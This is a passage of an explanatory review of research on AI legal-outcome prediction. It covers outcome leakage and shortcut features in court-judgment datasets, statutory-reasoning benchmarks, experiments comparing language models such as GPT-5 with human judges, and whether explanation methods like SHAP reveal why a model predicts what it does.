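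Steging and colleagues also tested a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must repair damage caused by a wrongful act. They reduced these rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 different cases. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98 to 99% on an ordinary test. The rules require that the act can be imputed to the person, and any of three grounds is enough for that. Seven of the eight combinations of these grounds satisfy this condition, so a network that always treated it as met would score 87.5% on the test dedicated to this condition. The trained networks scored 91 to 94% on that test. When none of the grounds was present, the most complex network gave an average output of 0.875, where the right answer was 0.

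These networks were tiny and received pre-coded facts, so their failures do not prove that a modern language model would fail on the same rules. But the flaw in the ordinary test also affects other models. If most losing cases lose on several grounds, a high score is weak evidence that a program has learned any one of them. Steging and colleagues add that officials usually refuse a benefit because of a single failure, which makes the ordinary test easier than an official's real work.

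### Judgments that contain their own outcome

Researchers who study real courts cannot generate cases at will, and a classifier that goes straight from text to outcome gives them no legal steps to inspect. Santosh and colleagues argue that such classifiers often fail to provide usable justifications tied to legal concepts. Real judgments also introduce outcome leakage, a problem that the invented benefit did not have.

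*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) summarises a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 (7%) actually did. In many of the others, the model received text from the final judgment, including the verdict. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test, and say the same fault affects hundreds of machine-learning papers across the sciences.

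Even with the verdict deleted, the facts section of a judgment can reflect the result, because whoever wrote it may already have known the outcome. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, point out that the writer may omit facts that did not matter to the decision and stress those that did. They therefore distinguish classifying a judgment, which uses text written after the decision, from forecasting it, which uses only earlier documents. They also report that Aletras and colleagues left passages in their data where the court's arguments referred to the outcome. The 79% accuracy that Pasquale and Cashwell discussed was therefore too optimistic.

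The European Court of Human Rights publishes some documents early enough to make forecasting possible. When it asks a government to respond to an application, it issues a "communicated case" with a summary of the facts and questions for the government. It does this for about 15 to 20% of applications, often years before the judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues linked these documents to the later decisions and, on the same cases, compared models that read the communicated case with models that read the facts section of the final judgment. They concluded that forecasting is "a much harder task than simply classifying judgements".

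An earlier model by the same group classified finished judgments with an average accuracy of 75% across nine articles of the Convention. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes the group's public website, which forecasts pending cases from communicated documents and was right about 70% of the time. The two figures come from different cases, so the five-point difference is only a rough guide to the gap between classifying finished judgments and forecasting pending cases.

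Leakage cannot explain the whole gap, because early documents also contain less legitimate information. A communicated case gives the applicant's version of events, while the facts in the judgment also include the state's side. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, warns in its review of JURI SAYS that the prediction rests on a partial account of what the judge considered. The law may also change between the two documents. However, the court's questions may help a forecaster by showing how the court sees the complaint. In one Hungarian case, the court asked whether "cramped prison conditions" had breached Article 3.

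Early documents can also be poor evidence in other settings. Medvedeva and colleagues describe a study in which Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether an American bar association would investigate a complaint against a lawyer. Predictions from the text of the complaint reached an F1 of at most 0.52. The score rose to 0.70 after staff had assigned codes to the allegations. Part of what a model appears to predict from a later document may therefore be work that the institution's staff have already done.

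A language model's training data may also include the judgment or commentary on it, which can leak the outcome. Removing the verdict from the input does not help if the model has memorized the case. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this kind of leakage with programming problems, where GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems published before its training data ended and none of ten recent ones.

### Leaking phrases in the Employment Tribunal

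Researchers rarely get the documents that parties file in the UK Employment Tribunal, so Watson and colleagues looked for leakage inside the published judgments. For each of 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, the models received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a fact summary of about 80 tokens. A language model wrote the summaries and was instructed to leave out the outcome. It also labelled the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert labelled those of the 1,128 test claims using the full judgments.

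The best model gave a weight to each of the 5,000 most frequent three-word sequences, much as the Strasbourg model of Aletras and colleagues did, and reached a macro-F1 of 62.27 out of 100. The language model DeepSeek scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. Two doctoral students who specialised in employment law read the same summaries and scored about 51.

The students also marked any claim whose text gave away its result, and 289 test claims, about a quarter, were marked by at least one student. Every conventional classifier except one did better on these claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words as input, so it could not recognise phrases such as "judgment for claimant".

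Watson and colleagues then had DeepSeek sort the 5,000 phrases according to whether they disclosed the result. It picked out 200, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". Three experiments measured what these phrases contributed:

| Version of the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 leaking phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, leaking ones masked in the test | 60.85 |
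| Retrained without the leaking phrases | 61.62 |

The 200 phrases were nearly sufficient for prediction but hardly necessary. A model that saw only these phrases outscored the doctoral students. Masking them lowered the original model's score by 1.42 points, and retraining recovered about half of that. Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit leaks when they can but also find useful signals without them, so researchers can still use published judgments if they check them for leaks.

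The 1.42-point difference is too small to be strong evidence on its own. Sampling error could move a single score on 1,128 claims by about that much, although comparing versions of a model on the same claims reduces the uncertainty.

The list of phrases is the weakest part of the study. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 22 (73%). DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is close to chance. Watson and colleagues argue that the list needs to capture many strong cues but does not have to be precise. That is reasonable for testing whether such cues matter, but the imprecision makes the exact scores hard to interpret.

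Some of the 200 phrases may not be leaks. One of the strongest signs of a win was "unauthorised deduction from", which probably comes from the name of a type of claim, unauthorised deduction from wages. A claimant knows before the hearing that she is bringing such a claim. If these claims succeed more often than others, the phrase is legitimate information for a forecast, and the score of 56.07 overstates how well a model can predict from leakage alone. The list must also have missed some leaks, because a judge can reveal the result in other words or by the choice of which facts to mention. Leakage may therefore still account for part of the retrained model's score of 61.62.

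The outcome labels also don't distinguish procedure from merits. Annotators had to label a claim a loss if the tribunal rejected it on the merits or dismissed it as out of time, or if the claimant settled or withdrew it. A model that correctly predicted "loss" for Ms Hale would get the same credit whether it based the prediction on her late filing or on the mistaken view that her dismissal was fair. It would also get credit for predicting "loss" for a claimant whose employer had paid her to settle.

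### Leaked outcomes and irrelevant facts

Whether information was available before the judgment is a separate question from whether it is a legal ground. The late-claim example shows how the two can come apart:

| Information in the input | Available before judgment | Bears on a legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Hale filed on day 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Ms Hale has a lawyer | Yes | No |
| "The tribunal finds that she could have filed on time" | No | Yes |
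| The facts section is very short because the claim failed at the outset | No | No |

Removing leakage deletes the last two rows, which makes the test a fairer measure of forecasting. The lawyer remains as an input, and a model that relies on it can forecast well for the population as a whole. Watson and colleagues say their retrained model used "genuine legal signals", but their experiments do not establish that. The remaining phrases might describe the employer's reasons for a dismissal or identify a type of claimant who tends to lose, and either would raise the score.

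To tell these apart, researchers would need dedicated tests like those of Steging and colleagues, with pairs of claims that differ in a single legal condition, as the variations on Ms Hale's claim did. A prediction that changed with the filing date would be better evidence that the model relies on a legal ground than any score on unaltered cases, though the model might still have learned the wrong number of days.

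### The word "represented" at Strasbourg

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) worked with a lawyer who specialises in that court to find legally irrelevant signals. They started with a widely used dataset in which about half the training cases ended in a violation. Of the 3,549 cases labelled "non-violation", 2,608 were inadmissible, so the court had never decided whether there was a violation.

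The facts section of an inadmissible case almost always opens with a standard sentence on the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In admissible cases, the court puts this information in an earlier section, which the dataset leaves out. The word "represented" therefore appeared in 68% of non-violation cases and 17% of violation cases. For the same reason, the first paragraph number in the text averaged 1.8 in non-violation cases and 6.1 in violation cases.

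Neural networks used both signals. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation reversed the prediction. A model trained with the paragraph numbers fell from a macro-F1 of 81.23 to 51.16, about the level of guessing, when the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases. A model trained without the numbers scored 82.67, so the shortcut was unnecessary, as in the tribunal study. Here, however, a model that had learned to use the shortcut depended on it heavily.

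Paragraph numbers leak the outcome because they reflect how the court drafts a decision once it knows that a case is inadmissible. Everyone knows the respondent state from the start, so its identity is not leakage. Some states lose more often than others, but no judge may find a violation because of which country is the respondent. T.Y.S.S and colleagues wanted their model to ignore the state, the length of the text and a list of suspicious words.

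Their method, adversarial training, adds components to the network that try to work out each unwanted attribute from the network's internal representation of the case. Training then minimises

*L*(outcome) − λ₁*L*(state) − λ₂*L*(length) − λ₃*L*(words)

where each *L* measures how badly the network or the added component does at its task, and each λ sets how much that attribute counts. The minus signs reward a representation from which the outcome is easy to predict and the unwanted attributes are hard to recover.

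To test whether the corrections made the models rely more on legal grounds, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced each prediction with those an expert had marked as relevant. If the expert had marked five paragraphs, they counted how many of the model's top five were among them.

| Task | Random choice | Uncorrected model | All corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28% | 30% | 34% |
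| Which articles the state violated | 37% | 40% | 46% |

The uncorrected models matched the expert barely better than random choice did, and even the corrected models matched her on fewer than half the paragraphs. After correction, the macro-F1 on the first task rose only from 81.23 to 81.53, so the prediction scores alone would not have revealed that the models had started to rely on different passages.

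The comparison used only 25 test cases for the first task and 50 for the second, and its method for measuring each paragraph's influence is open to dispute. One lawyer drew up the list of suspicious words, which includes "detained" and "arrested" although Article 5 of the Convention is about detention. She counted a word as relevant only if it could enter legal reasoning on its own. A different lawyer might have kept some of the words she removed.

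Even after correcting for all these signals, a model can do well by recognising the type of complaint and predicting its usual result. In a second dataset, the court found a violation in 85% of the cases where the applicant had alleged a breach of the right to a fair trial, but in only 31% of those that alleged discrimination. When the researchers told a model which articles the applicant had invoked, it reached a macro-F1 of 68.23. A lawyer most needs to know why an applicant lost when the applicant had alleged a breach and the court rejected it. When the researchers counted only those cases as non-violations, the score fell to 58.95.

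### Punctuation and function words

*Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found shortcuts with even less legal content in Legal-BERT, a language model trained further on legal texts. The study used European Court of Human Rights cases and American contracts, hiding one word or punctuation mark at a time and measuring how far the prediction moved. Those with the most influence were mainly punctuation marks and function words such as "the". In one case, removing a square bracket changed the prediction from no violation to violations of five articles.

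This does not mean that the model relied on punctuation overall, because the researchers counted how often each word appeared among the most influential 5%, and common words have more chances to appear there. The researchers write that irrelevant changes made Legal-BERT alter at least 14.4% of its judgments, but their table of results shows less than 1% for the cases on violations. Longformer and BigBird, two models designed for long texts, were less stable. Hiding single words changed their predictions in 18% and 17% of tests, respectively.

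Chen and colleagues reduced the influence of such words by steering the model towards phrases that express who did what to whom. This raised the macro-F1 for predicting violations from 66.0 to 68.5. However, the filter has limited legal value because it selects phrases by their grammar. It would discard a stray bracket but keep "the claimant hired a lawyer", which also states who did what.

### The precedents behind a prediction

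Courts also justify decisions with earlier cases, so another way to look for legal grounds is to examine which past cases affected a model's prediction. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) compared the training cases that influenced a model with the precedents that the European Court of Human Rights relied on.

The direct way to measure a past case's influence would be to remove it, retrain the model and see how the new prediction changes. With about 8,000 training cases, that would mean 8,000 retrainings. Valvoda and Cotterell used an approximation instead:

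influence(*z*, *z*′) = −∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here *z* is the past case, *z*′ is the new one, and ℓ is the model's error on a case. The gradient ∇ℓ is how that error responds to small changes in the model's weights, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the trained weights. The formula estimates how much the error on the new case would change if the past case counted slightly more in training.

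They then sorted the precedents into those the court applied and those it distinguished. A court that cites a precedent applies it if it reaches the same result, and distinguishes it if it reaches a different result because the facts differ. Suppose a tribunal had once excused a claimant who was in a coma until day 95. It would distinguish that case when it rejected Ms Hale's claim, since nothing had prevented her from filing. A model that imitated this reasoning would have to account for both the similarity between the cases and the difference that decides them.

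The models mostly failed to rely on legal grounds. Valvoda and Cotterell measured agreement by Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest value was 0.18, for past cases in which applicants had invoked the same articles and the court had reached the same finding of a violation. Even this may reflect little more than the subject of the complaint, because it covers every past case on the same articles. The values for distinguished cases ranged from −0.026 to 0.020, and the highest value for the applied precedents that the judges cited was 0.013.

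Models that predicted better did not agree more with the judges. The model with the highest F1, 0.68, had an overall correlation of 0.085 with the judges, while the model with the lowest, 0.64, had a correlation of 0.137. On the articles with the most training cases, one type of model agreed less with the judges about distinguished precedents, so Valvoda and Cotterell doubt that more data would solve the problem.

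The low figures partly reflect the use of citations to measure relevance. Judges cite only a few of the cases they could, so a relevant past case may not appear in the judgment, and a ranking of thousands of cases will then match the citations poorly. The court is also not strictly bound by its own precedents, although Valvoda and Cotterell treat them as binding. These objections weaken the comparison with cited cases more than the finding on distinguished cases, where the correlation stayed near zero even when the researchers counted every past case on the same articles.

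## Whether language models can apply a statute by themselves

The classifiers tested on Strasbourg and Employment Tribunal cases learned from past outcomes without being given the law. A language model can read a statute along with the facts of a case, so researchers can test whether it applies the statute's rules. *System L* (Li, Feng and Ng, 2026) argues that current models recognise patterns well but have trouble with sustained multi-step logic and explicit rule-following.

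### Five rules and one tax bill

An invented tax statute shows where the trouble might come from.

1. Tax is 10% of the first $20,000 of taxable income and 25% of the rest.
2. Taxable income is income minus $6,000, or minus $9,000 for a head of household.
3. A head of household is a person who is unmarried and who shared a home with a dependent child for more than half the year.
4. A married person counts as unmarried if the spouse lived elsewhere for the last six months of the year, unless the couple filed a joint return.
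5. A dependent child is a son or daughter under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student.

Alice earned $50,000. Her husband Bob, who earned $80,000, moved out on 10 May and did not come back. They filed separate returns. Their son Charlie, a full-time student aged 20, lived with Alice all year.

To calculate that Alice owes $7,250, a program has to follow the references between the rules. Rule 1 uses her taxable income, which depends on whether she is a head of household under rules 4 and 5. Rule 3 has two elements, and Alice must meet both.

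The exceptions are nested. Alice is married, which would normally exclude her under rule 3, but she counts as unmarried because Bob was absent from July to December. A joint return would have cancelled that exception. Charlie is over the ordinary age limit and qualifies only because he is a student.

The program then subtracts $9,000 and divides the remaining $41,000 between the two rates:

10% × $20,000 + 25% × $21,000 = $7,250

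It also has to ignore Bob's salary, which no rule mentions. One mistake at any point changes the bill:

| Mistake | Taxable income | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | $41,000 | $7,250 |
| Overlooks the higher age limit for students | $44,000 | $8,000 |
| Treats Alice as married | $44,000 | $8,000 |
| Applies 25% to all her taxable income | $41,000 | $10,250 |
| Adds Bob's salary to hers | $121,000 | $27,250 |

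Two different mistakes lead to $8,000, so the wrong figure alone isn't enough to tell which one a model made. A model can also make a mistake and still reach the right figure. If Alice and Bob had filed a joint return, $8,000 would be correct, and a model that had missed rule 4 altogether would get full marks.

School mathematics problems and tax problems both take several steps. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) points out that school mathematics problems use a small set of universal arithmetic rules, which a model learns in training. A tax problem adds rules that the model finds only in the documents it receives, such as an age limit that a legislature could just as well have set at 21.

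### The SARA tests

The names Alice, Bob and Charlie come from SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), which has been the standard test of applying statutes since Holzenberger et al. (2020) published it in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. It consists of nine sections of the US tax code and 376 short cases written by people. In 100 cases, the program has to calculate how much tax somebody owes. In the other 276, it has to determine whether a statement about the case follows from the statute or contradicts it.

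SARA also includes a version of the statutes and cases in the logic language Prolog. This version answers every question correctly, but building it took a lot of work. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (2021) notes that specialists had to write the rules in Prolog and translate the facts of each case.

According to *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (2024), the early language model BERT barely beat a program that always gives the most common answer, mostly because there was so little training data. GPT-3 did significantly better, helped by prompts that made it write out its steps.

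*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) left out the 100 tax-amount cases because GPT-3 reasoned poorly with sums in the thousands of dollars. These were the hardest questions to answer by luck, since a guess at a tax bill is almost never right, while a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. The remaining test was small, with 72 questions that included numbers and 28 that did not. A score of 80% on 28 questions has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

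OpenAI used SARA at the launch of GPT-4 in 2023 to show that the new model reasoned better. *LegalBench* (Guha et al., 2023) included SARA in a large collection of legal tasks because it combines defeasible rules with reasoning about time and numbers. For the yes-or-no questions, the *LegalBench* prompt contains only the relevant provision, so the model does not have to find it. For the tax amounts, the prompt contains all the statutes.

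The law in SARA is also easier to apply because its makers edited the nine sections to remove ambiguity and make them self-contained. Guha and colleagues add that real questions of this kind usually don't have a strictly yes-or-no answer. SARA and its answers have been public since 2020, so they may be in a recent model's training data.

### Scores of newer models

Researchers still treat SARA as a difficult test. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses 96 of the tax-amount cases and requires the exact dollar figure. *Imprompt* (July 2026) uses the yes-or-no questions and attributes the difficulty to rules in different sections depending on one another, as Alice's taxable income depended on her marital status.

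*DeonticBench* (April 2026) contains 6,232 tasks in which a model has to apply written rules to facts. It tested eight general-purpose language models and three coding models. All of them struggled on the hard subsets, and longer reasoning did not consistently help. This result fits better with models misreading a fact or picking the wrong rule early, then reasoning from there, than with slips in long calculations, because extra reasoning should have removed many of those slips.

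The contract tests by Sójka and Kowalczyk suggest the same thing, since most of the models' errors came from tying a calculation to the wrong condition.

In November, *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared models on a statutory-law benchmark called ChJGBench. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest average score of the general-purpose models, 0.747. Models specialised for law did worse because they were built on older, weaker language models. The general-purpose models still fell short on some tasks that need precise legal knowledge.

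Sentencing scores, such as those in the L4M study, are harder to interpret because legal rules only partly determine a sentence. Where a statute allows anything up to three years, a model could apply it perfectly and still differ from the judge by many months. The Korean drink-driving guidelines would make a cleaner test because they use thresholds and counts.

Stronger models have come out since most of these tests, so the scores are a better guide to which features of a statute cause errors than to how often the newest models fail.

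### A war crimes appeal

Benchmarks score models against an answer key. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran instead gave models the same case files that judges had ruled on in earlier experiments, and compared the models' decisions with the judges'.

The first file came from a real appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, had supported a Bosnian Serb army that committed crimes against civilians. The trial judges convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes, and the appeal judges reversed the conviction. The appeal depended on whether aiding and abetting requires the aid to be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

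Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had varied this file in two ways and asked 31 US federal judges to decide the appeal. Half the judges received a precedent that treats specific direction as an element, which pointed to reversal. The others received one that does not, which pointed to upholding the conviction. The defendant's character, which had no legal relevance, also varied. He was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant Serb who mocked the tribunal.

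The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Their written reasons did not mention the defendant's character. Law students who later decided the same case followed the precedent more and were less influenced by the defendant.

In *Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the file to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as the students had. Several other language models did much the same.

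In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. They report that it acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. So in this case GPT-4o predicted judges poorly because it followed precedent well, which is the opposite of what critics of learned models would expect.

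### A car accident in one of two states

The next experiment used a car accident case because a war crimes appeal is not ordinary judicial work. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given the case to 61 federal judges, who each had 50 minutes to decide it. A passenger is badly hurt while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law, as it then stood, would cap such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

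The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule, which is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court chooses the state that has the "most significant relationship" with the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and the parties lived in the other:

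correct law = state of the accident, if the court is in Wyoming
correct law = state where both parties lived, if the court is in South Dakota

They also varied which party deserved more sympathy, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. Together the variations gave eight versions of the file.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave each version to GPT-5 in 25 separate runs, 200 in all. GPT-5 chose the correct law every time. The judges had done so 52% of the time. Subtracting the gaps that Posner and Saran report from 100% gives the judges' record in each version:

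| Court | Accident | Correct law | Judges correct, sympathetic plaintiff | Judges correct, sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 18% | 33% |

On average, fewer than eight judges decided each version, so the individual percentages are rough. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5.

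The design tests whether a model relies on legal grounds, because no single fact reveals the answer. A program that looked only at the court, or only at the place of the accident, would be right half the time. GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard in every run and the Wyoming rule in none, so it always chose the law of the state where the parties lived. It would have had a perfect score on the South Dakota cases alone, but its score across both courts was 50%.

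Other models fell between these results:

| Model | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Apart from GPT-4o, the models that scored below 75% are the ones that answer without first working through the problem at length. The two models with perfect scores also came out later than the others.

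Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5 had learned the answer in advance. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part. If GPT-5 had relied on its training data about Kansas, its answers might have stated that no cap exists, but they consistently described the law as the file did. GPT-5 also could not name the study that the file came from and several times wrongly attributed it to the law professor Cass Sunstein. The result did not change when they told GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy.

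### What 200 correct answers establish

If the claim that learned models cannot follow rules is about their behaviour, these results are strong evidence against it. GPT-5 changed its decision whenever a legally relevant fact required a change and kept the same decision when only the parties' characters changed. Bench-Capon used an invented benefit to identify networks that had not learned all its conditions, and GPT-5 passed a similar test.

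Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is harder to settle this way. GPT-5's record is what we would expect if a model trained on correlations can apply rules at a higher level, but it does not prove this, because a decision that matches the rule can still have another cause. The model's written reasons may not reveal that cause. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner himself said it is unclear whether the reasons an AI system gives are what motivated its decision.

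Posner and Saran compare the 200 runs to repeated answers from one person, so the runs shouldn't be counted as 200 judges or 200 cases either. Finding no errors in 200 runs suggests an error rate below about 1.5% on these eight files, but it doesn't set a similar limit for a new case.

The task was also short. The file stated the question, limited the answer to two states, and contained both sides' arguments and every source they cited, so GPT-5 did not have to identify the issue, find the law or settle the facts. The calculation for Alice takes more linked steps than the choice between Kansas and Nebraska, and the tax code has far more than five rules.

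### Whether the judges were wrong

Posner and Saran count a decision as correct when it matches the experimenters' answer, then question that answer for half the cases. Under the South Dakota test, courts weigh the place of the injury, the place of the conduct, the parties' homes and the centre of their relationship. According to an official comment, a shared home state is "likely" to matter most when the issue is damages. One judge nevertheless applied Kansas law, reasoning that the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment were all there and that Rodgers may have been living in Nebraska only because of a prison term. Posner and Saran are not sure this is an error.

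The gap between GPT-5 and the judges is smaller without South Dakota, but it remains. Under Wyoming's rule, where the answer is not in doubt, GPT-5 was right in 100% of cases and the judges in 77%, if each version in the table counts equally. Posner and Saran found that difference statistically significant.

But if the standard allows two answers, GPT-5's uniform results in South Dakota look less impressive. In 100 runs, it never gave weight to the place of the accident. It may have treated "likely" as "always", which would misapply the standard.

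The judges' errors also tended to go against the Kansas cap. Only 31% of the judges applied it, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman two thirds of her compensation, and that the vaguer South Dakota test made it easier to avoid the cap. The judges fell 17 percentage points short of the expected use of the cap under that standard, and 8 points short under the rule. Other judges probably made mistakes, most commonly about where Parker lived when the accident happened.

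Posner and Saran are not convinced that a judge who always follows the rules is a better judge, and in the lecture Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Legal realists have long argued that judges depart from rules for moral and practical reasons, and that this helps the law develop and the public accept it. On that view, a perfectly formalist AI judge would be a danger to the rule of law. Claude wrote the 2025 post on the war crimes study from their paper. Where the post recommended AI for cases in which strict rule-following is desirable, Posner and Saran added that they doubt there are many such cases.

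Courts sometimes turn their objections to a rule into law. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages of this kind, but they did so openly and gave reasons that others could challenge. A judge who quietly applies the wrong state's law changes nothing for the next claimant and gives the defendant no reasoning to challenge on appeal. The experiments did not measure whether the judges' departures from the rule led to better results, so the comparison with students cannot show that experience made the judges wiser. A judge who follows the rule every time has obvious advantages for Ms Hale's employer, or for anyone who planned around a 90-day deadline.

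### Failures that remain

Finding the legal question is harder than answering it once somebody has stated it. Li, Feng and Ng give the example of a man whom a car hits on a marked crossing while he is pushing an e-bike with a top speed of 28 km/h. Liability depends on whether he counts as a pedestrian, and a model has to notice for itself that the bike puts this in doubt. They also object that current systems tend to apply a doctrine as a checklist and to cite a precedent because it shares keywords with the case. Their paper proposes a system to fix this but does not test it, and it does not measure how often the newest models fail in these ways.

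Language models have become more consistent, at least on short files. Posner and Saran describe a 2025 study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win a series of invented disputes. Some models gave different answers to the same question in up to half of the cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave consistent answers in the car accident case. Models are less reliable on long statutes with many linked conditions, as *DeonticBench* and the contract tests show.

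Other cases have no settled answer to test against. Eric Alston and William Lehr describe three kinds in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). In the first, the facts are of a type the law did not anticipate. In the second, the facts are clear but the legal standard leaves open which side of the line they fall on. In the third, the judge has to weigh values that have no common measure. The claimant whose deadline passed while the court's website was down is an example of the first kind. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit to help judges interpret contracts and statutes.

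Models can also disagree sharply where the law allows more than one answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if the other party would be fully compensated. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. GPT-5 was just as uniform on the car accident, so a model that gives the same answer in every run may be following a settled rule or only its own tendency.

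## Whether a system's stated reasons explain its prediction

GPT-5 followed the law in every run of the car accident case, but its opinions could not show whether the reasons they gave had produced the decisions. Other predictive systems offer lists of words, highlighted passages or similar cases instead of opinions, and it is just as uncertain whether these reflect how the systems reached their predictions.

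### Cause, justification and persuasion

An explanation can identify what caused a system's output, give legal grounds that would justify the decision, or persuade a reader. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies the cause and plausible if people find it convincing.

Ms Hale's case shows that a system can supply any one of these without the other two. She filed ten days late without an excuse, she has a lawyer, and her employer has never given a reason for dismissing her.

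| Program | Explanation it prints | Cause? | Legal justification? | Persuasive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts success for anyone with a lawyer | "Has a lawyer: +24 points" | Yes | No | No |
| Rejects every claim with a short facts section | A page of logical code that derives inadmissibility from the dates | No | Yes | Not to a reader who cannot follow code |
| Predicts success for anyone with a lawyer | A fluent opinion about the employer's silence | No | No | Yes, unless the reader checks the dates |

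Which explanation is useful depends on the reader. A developer checking whether a system relies on shortcuts needs to know what caused its prediction, while Ms Hale needs the legal justification to decide whether to appeal.

### Weighted words

Aletras and colleagues explained their Strasbourg model by listing the 20 most frequent phrases in each of the topics, or groups of related phrases, with the largest weights. They labelled each topic by hand, for example "Enforcement of domestic judgments and reasonable time". The weights faithfully reflect how the model reaches its predictions, because it only adds up weighted features. But a lawyer would recognise only the labels as legal grounds, and the researchers wrote those themselves.

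They defend the topics as patterns of fact that match the court's settled case law. For example, one topic about social policy counted against a violation of the right to private and family life, an area where the court leaves states wide discretion. They also admit that one topic was uninformative. Its typical cases involved a death, and it counted against a violation of Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. In cases such as *Buldan v. Turkey*, the applicants had complained mainly about the right to life, and the court rarely considered Article 3 separately. The model correctly predicted no violation of Article 3, but a reader could not tell from the topic's list of words that the court had seen no need to decide the point.

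### Feature scores

Most newer models are too complex to interpret this way, so researchers estimate how much each word or fact matters without examining the model's internals. A method called LIME deletes words at random to make many variants of a text, records the model's prediction for each variant, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights describe the model's behaviour only for texts close to the original.

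Another method, SHAP, starts from the average prediction and adds the facts of the case one at a time. A fact's score is the change in the prediction when that fact is added, averaged over every order in which the facts could be added. In the late-claim example, 46% of all claimants won, and the model gives a claimant with a lawyer a 70% chance. SHAP would therefore expose the shortcut by giving Ms Hale's lawyer a score of +24 percentage points and her filing date a score of 0.

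However, the scores do not show how the facts combine. Suppose the law bars a claim if it is late AND nothing prevented timely filing. One program applies this rule, but a faulty one rejects a claim if it is late OR nothing prevented timely filing. In the table, 1 means rejection.

| Facts supplied | Correct program (AND) | Faulty program (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 1 |
| No obstacle | 0 | 1 |
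| Late, no obstacle | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP score of each fact | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A fact changes the result only when it is added second in the correct program and only when it is added first in the faulty one, so its average contribution is 0.5 in both. A lawyer who saw only Ms Hale's scores could not tell the programs apart, although the faulty one would also reject the late claimant who had been in a coma.

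### Highlighted passages

A program can also mark the passages that mattered. One way to find them is to hide a passage and measure the effect:

influence = P(outcome | full text) − P(outcome | text without the passage)

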